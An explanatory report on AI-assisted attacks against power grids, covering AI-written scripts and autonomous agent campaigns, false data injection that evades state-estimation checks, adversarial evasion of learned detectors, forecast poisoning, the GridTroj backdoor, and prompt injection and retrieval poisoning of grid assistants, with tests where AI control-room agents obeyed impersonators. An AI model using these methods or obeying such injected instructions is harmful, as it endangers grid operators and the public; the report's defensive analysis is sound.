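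Attackers have already used AI at every stage of an intrusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Collectively, their users had used AI for all 14 types of goal in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic chose accounts with detailed records, so the sample is not representative of attackers in general.

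Banning accounts does not affect people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested such models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found two of them comparable to closed models released four or five months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in its 2025 tests. CBINEWS also reports that researchers at the University of Toronto used a free model from 2025 to build a worm that found and exploited known weaknesses as it spread through a test network.

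### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

The clearest official account of AI in attacks on industrial equipment is the advisory on the Siemens S7 family of PLCs that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued on 19 August 2026. The agencies listed energy among the most targeted sectors, along with manufacturing, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

The attackers used internet scanning services to find S7 controllers that were reachable and poorly protected. They then used AI to write scripts from public information about the devices and freely available automation software. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The attackers took advantage of owners who had kept default passwords or set up only minimal protection.

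The agencies judged that the activity was probably long-term reconnaissance, meant to build skills and prepare for later disruption. They wrote that AI had "dramatically" reduced the time and expertise needed to develop working attack scripts. They did not name the attackers, count the victims or explain how they knew that AI had written the code. The advisory is strong evidence that such attacks were under way, but no one can calculate from it how much time AI saved.

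This was an attack using AI, and the targets were conventional controllers.

### The July 2026 campaign in Taiwan

The published evidence shows that AI agents scanned at least seven energy companies in July 2026. Some reports, including one from CBINEWS, state that the agents broke into the companies, but the evidence does not show this.

The account comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that found an archive of about 1,400 files left by the attackers. According to Dream's blog post, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the operation attacked government systems and then moved on to IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency, a government email system and seven or more energy companies, "scanning them all in parallel for misconfigurations, exposed admin interfaces, and exploitable vulnerabilities". The quoted passage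 does not report a successful break-in at any of the energy companies, though Dream may have further evidence about them.

The wording became less exact as the story spread. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), summarising the *Financial Times*, says the attackers "expanded their operations" to the companies, which could mean that they scanned the companies' systems or broke into them. Five days after the *Financial Times* report, CBINEWS listed the companies among the systems the attackers had compromised.

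The government break-ins are much better documented. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the system ran up to eight agents at a time in 12 waves over about four days. It cracked 85 employee accounts, largely by guessing predictable passwords, and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers using AI agents had targeted government agencies. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders could not check the finer details.

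Accounts also differ on how independently the agents worked. SecureWorld called the attack fully autonomous in its headline, Dream called it "near-autonomous", and the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep pointed out to Blanchard and Satter that a person still had to choose whom to attack and set the objective. It is unclear whether a person or the software added the energy companies as targets. Either way, once the system existed, scanning several more organisations at the same time would have taken little extra effort.

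### Tests of AI as an industrial attacker

In October 2026 Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, published an experiment with ten AI models. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets and asked it to work out the steps to reach a specific objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts to produce a complete attack plan.

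| Models | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Strongest open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so the gap between 90% and 36% is far too large to be due to chance. The lower scores of three supposedly leading models suggest that general ability is a poor predictor of performance on this task. Frenos did not name the models, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison or find out whether some models scored badly because they refused to help.

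The success rates apply only to plans, which the models did not have to carry out against a working plant. The models also received target information that a real attacker would have to collect. However, Frenos used a simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas expects that better supporting software would have raised the scores. Frenos has a commercial interest in the result because alarm about attacks on utilities helps it sell security tests. Its chief executive, Brian Proctor, is the specialist who overstated the agencies' warning about contractors.

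The consultancy Booz Allen tested whether AI models could carry out an attack. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The test took place in an isolated laboratory, without the staff and safety procedures of a working plant, and Booz Allen sells security services.

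*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a government study by AISI, provides a check on these vendors. AISI had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance kept rising as the models received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. This supports Thomas's view that a modest setup can understate what an attacker with more resources could achieve.

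### Do attackers need AI?

Many attackers do not specifically choose power companies or engineering firms. Someone who finds an internet-connected controller that still has its factory password can log in without help from a language model. When CBINEWS reported on the summer's water attacks on 17 August, there was no evidence that the attackers had used AI.

The Siemens advisory, which came out two days later, makes it more plausible that AI helped in the water attacks but does not establish it. Sabin notes that the AI-written scripts targeted a type of device that had played a key role in those attacks. However, the agencies described reconnaissance and preparation, and did not attribute the disruption at the waterworks to the scripts.

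According to SecureWorld, fewer than 10% of the world's OT networks have any monitoring, and in most of the Dragos cases that began with a hunch, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Even a complete log would show only which commands reached a controller, and usually not whether a person or a model had written them. The lack of evidence for AI in the water attacks therefore does little to rule it out, although weak passwords are enough to explain how most of the intruders got in.

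Access may not be the main obstacle for attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers roughly forty incidents that Kaspersky ICS CERT collected for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and in those the attackers understood it better. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced open refrigeration valves that most attackers would not have known to choose, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors.

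John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects this protection to weaken. Hultquist argues that industrial control systems were safer when only a few experts understood them, and that an attacker can now have an AI agent learn how they work. The laboratory results support this expectation. But the Taiwan campaign relied on ordinary weaknesses in office and government systems, and the Siemens advisory describes attackers who were still studying their targets. Neither shows AI supplying the engineering knowledge needed to damage a plant.

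## How can false data mislead forecasting and monitoring models?

An attacker can influence a power grid by falsifying the data that operators and their software rely on, without sending a command to any equipment. Research on this began with false data injection against state estimation, which involves no trained model. That attack still matters here because the standard check for bad data can miss it, which is why researchers proposed AI detectors, and because attacks on those detectors use the same mathematics.

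### How false measurements pass the standard check

A control centre collects more measurements than it strictly needs, so that the surplus can reveal mistakes. Engineers often use a simplified, linear description of the grid called the DC model. Its unknowns are the voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The power on a line is proportional to the difference in angle between its two ends. The measurements then satisfy

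*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown angles and *e* is the list of meter errors. *H* is a matrix, a table of numbers that converts angles into expected readings. *H* depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties.

The state estimator looks for the angles that fit the readings best. It uses weighted least squares, which has a direct solution:

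*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The matrix *W* gives accurate meters more weight than inaccurate ones. The software then works out what the meters should have read, *Hx̂*, and calculates the overall mismatch ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, called the residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. A single broken meter usually produces a large residual because its reading doesn't fit those of nearby meters.

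Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that coordinated errors can get past this test. Suppose an attacker picks any list of angle errors *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

*x̂* + (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WHc* = *x̂* + *c*

and the new mismatch is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack, even though every estimated angle is now wrong by the amount the attacker chose. *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) explains that a better residual test would not help, because a grid actually in state *x* + *c* would produce the same readings. Detection therefore needs extra information about the grid's structure or physics.

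In an invented example, two parallel lines join two substations, and the one unknown is the difference in angle between them. For each degree of difference, the first line carries 10 MW and the second 20 MW. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures their total, which is 30 MW per degree. The true angle is 5 degrees, and the software reports bad data if the residual exceeds 5 MW. If the meters are equally accurate, the estimated angle in degrees is (10*z*₁ + 20*z*₂ + 30*z*₃) / 1,400, where *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the three readings in MW.

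| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated angle | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with small errors | 51 MW | 101 MW | 149 MW | 5.0° | 1.7 MW |
| One meter falsified | 71 MW | 101 MW | 149 MW | 5.1° | 20.4 MW |
| All three falsified, using *c* = 2° | 71 MW | 141 MW | 209 MW | 7.0° | 1.7 MW |
| The same attack without meter 3 | 71 MW | 141 MW | 149 MW | 5.7° | 37.5 MW |

The crude change to one meter barely moves the estimate and sets off the alarm. The coordinated change moves the estimate by two degrees, while the residual stays at 1.7 MW. But if the attacker tries the coordinated change without access to the third meter, it produces the largest residual.

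### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker first needs *H*. In the longer journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the grid's configuration changes often, because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only control centres have the current configuration. The attacker must also change the readings, either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or on their way to the control centre.

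The number of meters needed depends on how freely the attacker can choose them. The researchers ran simulations on IEEE test grids, published models that engineers use as common benchmarks. The 300-bus grid has 1,122 meters. An attacker who could pick any of them needed only four to introduce a hidden error of some kind, because each angle affects few meters. Introducing a specific error into one chosen angle took at most 27 meters.

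The attack was much harder when the meters were chosen at random. An attacker who controlled 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of success on the 300-bus grid and only about 10% on the 118-bus grid. The often-quoted figure of four meters therefore applies to an attacker who knows the grid's weakest spot and can reach those exact meters.

Later research relaxed some of the assumptions. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (2014) constructs hidden attacks from observed sensor data, even when the attacker sees only some of the sensors. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes a version for the more accurate, nonlinear AC model. The false data makes load appear to move between buses within an area without changing the total, so comparing total demand with total generation would not expose the attack. Liu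 and colleagues acknowledged that an experienced operator might notice it.

### Learned detectors and how to evade them

Because the residual does not reveal hidden attacks, researchers trained neural networks to recognise false data. Real measurements follow patterns that *H* does not describe. For example, loads in neighbouring towns tend to rise together. A hidden attack can satisfy the equations and still break those patterns. A network trained on many normal and falsified examples can learn to tell them apart.

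Such a detector is an AI component, and an attacker can evade it with a method described in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025). The attacker starts with a hidden attack *Hc* that the detector would catch, then looks for the smallest further change that makes the detector classify the readings as normal. A computer finds this change in small steps, each time calculating which adjustment most lowers the detector's estimated probability of an attack.

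An arbitrary adjustment would raise the residual again, so the attacker allows only adjustments of the form *Hd*, where *d* is another list of angle errors. The total false data is then *H*(*c* + *d*), which has the same form as before and leaves the residual unchanged. One set of readings now passes both checks. However, to hide a large error, the attacker must either distort the original plan more or make the error smaller.

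The tests used simulated 14-, 30- and 118-bus grids. The attacker knew the neural network completely and could falsify up to half of the grid's unknowns. The tests covered four fixed defences, including two kinds of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately manipulated examples. The defended networks classified 90% to 99% of normal readings and ordinary hidden attacks correctly. But when the attacker kept adapting to the defence, none of the four detected any attacks on any of the three grids.

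### Changing a forecast through its inputs

Forecasting models are exposed in a different way because some of their inputs come from outside the power company. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, examined what an attacker could do by changing only the temperatures that a weather service delivers. They trained three types of neural network on Swiss electricity demand and weather data from January 2015 to May 2017, keeping a fifth for validation and testing.

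The attacker did not know the models' internal parameters but had two ways to design an attack. The first was to train a substitute model on the same historical data, develop an attack against the substitute and then use that attack on the real model. The second was to query the real model, raising and lowering each temperature slightly to see how the forecast changed. The attacker could change any temperature by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C).

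| Forecasting model | Average error, honest data | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even a 1°F change in the temperature data moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, in a system whose demand was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The altered temperature curves still looked much like the originals. In a simplified simulation with seven generators, forecasts that the attacker had pushed too low left the system short of generating capacity on about three days in ten.

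The study shows that accuracy on normal data does not guarantee robustness. However, its substitute attack used the operator's own training data, and the researchers noted that the attack could be less effective with a smaller or different dataset.

A more recent study, *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026), found much less damage. It examined factories that save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap. The factories rely on price forecasts, which the study produced with a neural network that used predictions of demand, wind and solar output along with the previous day's prices. Kortmann and Cramer trained the network on German data from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on November 2024.

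Here the attacker knew the network exactly. One attack was designed to invert the day's price curve, so that a factory would run hardest when power was expensive. The researchers also removed obvious signs of tampering, such as solar output at night. When the changes were too small for a person to notice easily, factories kept about 90% of the financial benefit of flexible production. Larger changes could eliminate the profit.

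These results do not contradict the Swiss ones, because they concern a factory's production schedule rather than a grid operator's reserve plan. They do show that a forecasting error and the damage it causes are separate quantities. Kortmann and Cramer found that the direction of the false data mattered as well as its size. Their attack did not account for which price errors would hurt a particular factory most, so the 90% figure is not a worst case.

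### False voltages and a learned controller

When a model controls equipment directly, people have less opportunity to question a strange result. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, simulated such a controller on the IEEE 123-bus grid, a model of a local distribution network, with 20 solar installations added. The controller used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions earned the highest score. Once an hour, it adjusted solar inverters, batteries, voltage regulators and capacitor banks to keep voltages within 5% of normal and reduce losses.

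The attacker knew the controller's internal parameters and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal value. The researchers compared an attack that calculates its changes in one step with one that refines them over 20 steps. Each test covered 50 simulated days.

| Controller | Voltage violations, no attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
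| Trained against the one-step attack | – | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against the 20-step attack | – | 0 | 0 |

The 20-step attack caused far more violations than the one-step attack, even though it used smaller changes. It pushed 44% of the falsified readings to the limit, compared with 92% for the one-step attack. Well-aimed changes also did more harm than larger ones in the German price forecasts.

The allowed change was large, since a 10% error can make a normal voltage look well outside the permitted range. The simulation also passed the false values straight to the controller, whereas on a real network a check against neighbouring meters might catch some of them. The researchers tested the controllers with the same attack settings they had used in training, so the zeros in the last row do not show how the controllers would cope with a new kind of attack.

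### Poisoned data that looks like drift

Power companies regularly retrain forecasting models because demand gradually changes, or drifts, as customers install solar panels or buy electric cars. Retraining relies on the newest records being accurate, so an attacker who can alter them can poison the model.

Suppose a utility has a steady evening demand of 1,000 MW, retrains its forecasting model every month, and investigates any reading more than 3% away from the forecast. In the first month, an attacker lowers the recorded evening demand by 1%. The readings pass the check, and the retrained model predicts 990 MW. The attacker then lowers the records by another 1% each month. After six months the model predicts about 941 MW, almost 6% too low, though no reading has differed from the forecast by more than about 1%.

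If an attacker lowers the demand figures in a utility's archive, the records alone look the same as if customers had installed solar panels or saved energy. The utility could tell the difference by comparing the archive with a separate source, such as the metered output of its generators, but that would not help if the attacker only moved apparent demand from one district to another. Falsified data could also train a fault detector to treat the early signs of a failing transformer as normal.

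A backdoor is a more precise form of poisoning. The attacker adds training examples in which a particular pattern, the trigger, comes before a chosen false outcome. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its inputs. In *Mind the Intention* (2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues developed a backdoor called GridTroj for models that forecast solar and other local power sources, and tested it on four simulated distribution grids with 13 to 123 buses.

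Earlier backdoors were designed to produce a simple false forecast. GridTroj first calculates which hours and which kinds of error would be most costly for the grid, then searches the historical records for stretches of data that would cause such costs. It adjusts these slightly and uses them as the false forecast, which is less likely to look absurd because it resembles something that really happened.

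On clean inputs to the 33-bus grid, the backdoored model's average error was 0.172, compared with 0.163 for a model without the backdoor, so routine accuracy tests would probably not reveal the attack. When the trigger appeared, the grid ran much less efficiently. In the most complex of three tasks, which combined voltage control, energy storage and car charging, the gap between the actual and the best possible result rose from 0.031 to 0.278, averaged over the four grids. Voltage violations rose from 0.14% to 0.48%, so the attack was much more effective at wasting money than at pushing voltages out of range.

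Two anomaly detectors did almost no better than guessing, scoring 0.504 and 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checks for physically impossible data also found almost nothing, although they could catch older backdoors that produced data showing solar power at night or wind power that did not match the wind speed.

This attack is harder to carry out than the detection scores suggest, because the attacker has to influence the training and later insert the trigger into the live data. Chen, Xie and colleagues say their attacker has no access to the model's design or training, but in their experiments they trained the forecasting model and the trigger generator in alternation and adjusted the training to strengthen the backdoor. This setup fits a dishonest supplier of finished models better than an intruder who can only add records to a utility's archive.

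### Telling an attack from an unusual day

A defender who rejects every unusual reading will also discard accurate readings from real heatwaves. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish false data from real changes. They studied forecasters built on large pre-trained models, and assumed that an attacker might introduce false data gradually to imitate drift. Their detector combines six smaller models that each use a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the recent readings or how well the forecaster predicts data it has already received, and a seventh model that makes the final decision.

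The best version scored above 0.91 on all three demand datasets and against both attacks tested, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. Other versions dropped to about 0.78 in some tests. The anomaly detection built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting product, never scored above 0.32.

In a comparison of ways to combine the evidence, the best version caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean data. But if only one in every 1,000 stretches of data were false, the detector would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 stretches and raise about 2,200 false alarms. Only about 4% of its warnings would be real. The reported error rates suggest that around 40% of the data in the comparison was false, far more than any utility should expect.

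The system does not simply discard suspicious data. It finds a similar stretch in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the new readings. If nothing in the history is similar enough, it falls back on a simple forecast. This step shows how hard unusual conditions are:

| Conditions | Share of flagged data it tried to repair | Reduction in input error | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
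|---|---|---|---|
| Same season as the stored history | 94.2% | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 72.6% | 42.8% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 55.1% | 29.4% | 9.7% |

The repair works least well on the days when operators most need a good forecast. It also assumes that the stored readings are accurate. If an attacker has already poisoned them, the system will compare new readings with false ones.

### How realistic are the simulated attackers?

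All these experiments were simulations, and most of the attackers started with advantages that a real one would have to gain. Some had an exact copy of the model. Others also knew the grid's configuration or could change any reading. A real attacker would have to break into the right systems, find out how they currently work and keep altering the data without anyone noticing.

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor argue that simulating an attacker with full knowledge helps operators study the worst case, and a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less. However, the results show how much damage an attack could do once the attacker has overcome the obstacles to it, but not how often anyone would get that far.

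Learning about the model may be the easiest obstacle for an attacker to overcome. The Swiss experiment used a substitute model, and Shi and colleagues built their detector around forecasting models that anyone can download and study. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) adds that utilities increasingly run forecasts on cloud platforms, where an attacker may be able to query a model without entering the utility's network.

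An attacker who has learned how a model responds must still change the data that the utility uses. Weather data is the most plausible route because it comes from outside the utility, and one compromised feed could affect several forecasts. Falsifying measurements from many substations is much harder. An intruder with that much access might find it simpler to open circuit breakers, if the access also includes the controls. False data would make more sense for someone who can reach only the measurements, or who wants the damage to look like an operator's mistake.

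### Model-level defences and what they cost

Protecting meters works because a hidden attack has to be consistent across all meters. Liu and colleagues proved that an attack always exists if the attacker can reach more than *m* − *n* meters. A utility must therefore secure at least *n* of them, and they have to be the right ones. In the three-meter example, one is enough. On the 300-bus grid, it would take about 300 of the 1,122 meters, or 27%. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor note that the necessary upgrades, such as equipment that supports encryption, are expensive, but they give no amount. Utilities can instead verify selected values independently with phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

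Physical consistency checks require fewer resources and catch careless attacks, such as false data showing solar output at midnight. The GridTroj results and the German study both show that a careful attacker can avoid such mistakes, so passing these checks is weak evidence that data is genuine.

In most of these studies, robust training means adversarial training. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) also uses it to prepare a forecasting model for attacks that make its input data unavailable. Robust training usually makes models less accurate on normal data. Kortmann and Cramer cite two earlier studies, one on solar and one on wind forecasts, in which it had this effect while making the models more robust.

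Without an attack, Chung and Zhang's voltage controller scored slightly better than the ordinary version. The effect on equipment wear was mixed. Compared with the controller trained on the simpler attack, it made about 15% more switching operations per hour under the one-step attack and 13% fewer under the 20-step attack.

Fixed defences fail against attackers who study them, so Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor proposed a moving target defence. The operator replaces the single detector with ten slightly different ones that vote, and renews them regularly. The operator can also use devices on power lines to change the lines' reactance, an electrical property that affects how power divides between them. This changes *H*, so false data calculated for the old *H* no longer fits. The table gives their results for the 14-bus grid.

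| Defence | Attacks detected | Time to prepare the detectors | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten voting detectors | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Large changes to the lines, standard residual test | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Ten voting detectors and small changes to the lines | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

For a grid that spends $1 billion a year on generation, the combined defence would add about $1 million, compared with $16 million for large line changes alone. These figures exclude the price of the line devices, which the researchers assume the operator already owns.

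The moving defence was also tested against a weaker attacker than the fixed ones were. The attacker who defeated the fixed defences knew their latest settings, while the one facing the combined defence knew only how the grid and the detector were set up before the change. A moving defence is meant to leave attackers with outdated information, so the 99% figure depends on changing the system faster than an attacker can learn it. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that a change every few hours is enough. But an intruder inside the control centre could read each new configuration as soon as it took effect.

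## How can AI assistants and agents in grid operations be manipulated?

An attacker with no access to meters may still be able to mislead an AI assistant by planting false facts or instructions in the manuals, maintenance requests and fault tickets it reads. The evidence for this comes from simulated control rooms and general tests of language models, not from an attack on a working grid.

### How an assistant answers an operator

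Suppose an operator asks an AI assistant whether a line can go out of service tomorrow for repairs. The assistant searches a document library for the passages that best match the question, which might come from the maintenance request, the substation's switching procedure and a bulletin from the equipment manufacturer. It then combines the developer's standing instructions, the operator's question and the retrieved passages into a single text, called a prompt. The language model writes its answer as a continuation of that text.

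To check the repair plan, an agent might also use a power-flow solver to calculate how much power the remaining lines would carry. Other software runs the solver and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The model still chooses which case to run and how to describe the result.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that an injected instruction can influence which tool a model selects, what values it supplies and how it interprets the results. An accurate solver therefore offers no protection if the model runs it on the wrong line or leaves its warning out of the summary.

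### Why a model can treat a document as an instruction

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the form entry separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command.

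A language model has no such separation. It works through the prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly calculates

*p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

This is the probability of each possible next token *w*ₜ, given all the tokens before it. The calculation doesn't separate instructions from text the model is only meant to read. Developers can put markers around retrieved documents or train the model to ignore commands inside them. Both make attacks harder, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and training only shifts the probabilities. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can keep rewording a command.

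Resistance to prompt injection has improved, though it varies widely between models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a general benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.1%. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. The higher rates matter in a control centre because someone who can file one maintenance ticket can often file several.

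An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of attacks that OpenAI's automated tester typed directly into a chat, but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. A grid assistant receives its documents through those channels. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

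Retrieval poisoning may not involve a command, so better resistance to injected commands does not solve it. If someone changes a line's current limit in a manual from 800 to 1,000 amperes, a model that ignores every injected instruction can still repeat the wrong limit.

### From a tampered document to an unsafe switching action

Thapa and colleagues leave open the technical details of their scenario, in which a corrupted source leads an assistant to recommend an unsafe switching action. Switching advice is a realistic task for such a tool. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model trained to propose which lines to open during shutoffs meant to prevent wildfires.

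*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The software accepts the command because it has the correct form, but opening the line shifts power to other lines and may overload them. In the version below, the false instruction is in a vendor bulletin and a human operator makes the final decision.

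| Step | Condition that must hold | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker alters the bulletin | The attacker can write to the vendor's site or the utility's library | Digital signatures, or a comparison with the previous version |
| The library takes in the altered version | Nobody reviews changes to documents | Approval by the engineer responsible for that equipment |
| The assistant retrieves the false passage | The passage matches the question better than the genuine procedure does | A rule that ranks approved procedures first and shows any conflict |
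| The model recommends opening the line | The model accepts the passage as true, or obeys a command in it | Training and markers for outside text, which reduce the risk but do not remove it |
| No calculation reveals the overload | Nobody runs a power-flow study, or the study uses wrong data | A study by separate software with independently confirmed data |
| The operator opens the line | The operator reads the summary but not its source | A second person who checks the original procedure |

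The difficulty of the first step depends on the document. An attacker would probably have to break in to alter a vendor's bulletin, but a maintenance request may normally come from an outside company. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need an account. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines language models that read computer logs for security teams, and assumes the attacker can only send traffic to a company's public services. The logs record text from that traffic, which the model later reads. The assistant in the paper cannot run commands or call tools, but a misleading summary can still delay the response to an intrusion.

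The power-flow study is the strongest technical check in the table because it tests what the action would do, whatever text led to it. Rafy tested such a check on a simulated 14-bus grid, using a program that chose actions at random in place of a language model. Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, so the 421 unsafe actions it proposed in 500 attack trials do not measure how easily an attacker can manipulate a language model. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 of the unsafe actions through, while the power-flow check let none through.

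The check used the same grid model that Rafy had used to label the actions safe or unsafe, so a perfect score was expected. When the lines' true limits were 20% lower than the values the check used, it approved 30% of the unsafe actions. An attacker who corrupts both the bulletin and the record of line limits could therefore defeat two steps at once.

The steps also depend on each other in ways that don't involve shared data. If each of the six conditions held half the time, independently of the rest, the attack would succeed about once in 64 attempts. But an operator who knows that the assistant has run a power-flow study may feel less need to open the original procedure. The operator is then most likely to miss the error when the study has missed it too.

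If the operator accepts the advice, the false information can spread. Thapa and colleagues note that other tools may reuse it, which would delay containment and make recovery harder.

### Tests on simulated operators

Direct tests of such manipulation are rare and recent. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of AI-generated compliance documents, found no earlier literature on targeted injection attacks against industrial documents of this kind. Two studies have measured how language models acting as power or nuclear operators behave under attack.

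| Test | Trials | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control room, same recorded attacks on four models | 149 sessions per model | 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions |
| Nuclear control room, new attacks on two models | 574 sessions per model | 23.7% and 37.5% of sessions |
| Local power grid, misleading note and false sensor data | 29 unsafe requests per model | 2, 1 and 0 requests |
| Local power grid, innocent errors in the records | 23 unsafe requests per model | 4, 1 and 0 requests |

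In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five AI agents, all running on the same model, played the control-room team of a simulated nuclear plant, including a senior operator and an independent safety adviser. An attacker could send them up to ten messages per session as an outside organisation, a supposed colleague, a vendor or a compromised auxiliary agent. The attacker succeeded if the plant lost any of its six critical safety functions.

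The models rank differently in the two sets of results. When all four models faced the same recorded attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate (8.7%, against 11.4% for GPT-5.4 mini). When the attacker wrote new messages for each model, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than GPT-5.4 mini (37.5% against 23.7%). The recorded messages did not change in response to what a team did, which may partly explain why they succeeded less often. A buyer who looked at only one comparison could choose the wrong model.

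Impersonating a manager, regulator or vendor was the most effective kind of attack in the larger experiment, succeeding in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken, but other models may share the weakness. Anthropic described its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark, but the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of that model.

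Safeguards did not always help. With all ten optional protections switched on, the failure rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set-up, adding the AI safety adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from impersonators that the GPT adviser vetoed. A second agent that runs on the same model and has the same weakness is a poor independent check.

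A panel of different models might work better. Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. A panel that acted only when all four agreed would therefore have blocked all 149. Lee and colleagues caution that an attacker could adapt to the panel. A panel would also take longer and might refuse safe actions.

The power-grid test used more recent models. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 decided whether solar installations on a simulated local grid could export more power. Granting some of these requests would have pushed the voltage above its limit. The agents could consult the estimated state of the grid, predict the effect of an action and read individual customer meters. Xia ran 1,500 trials across all conditions.

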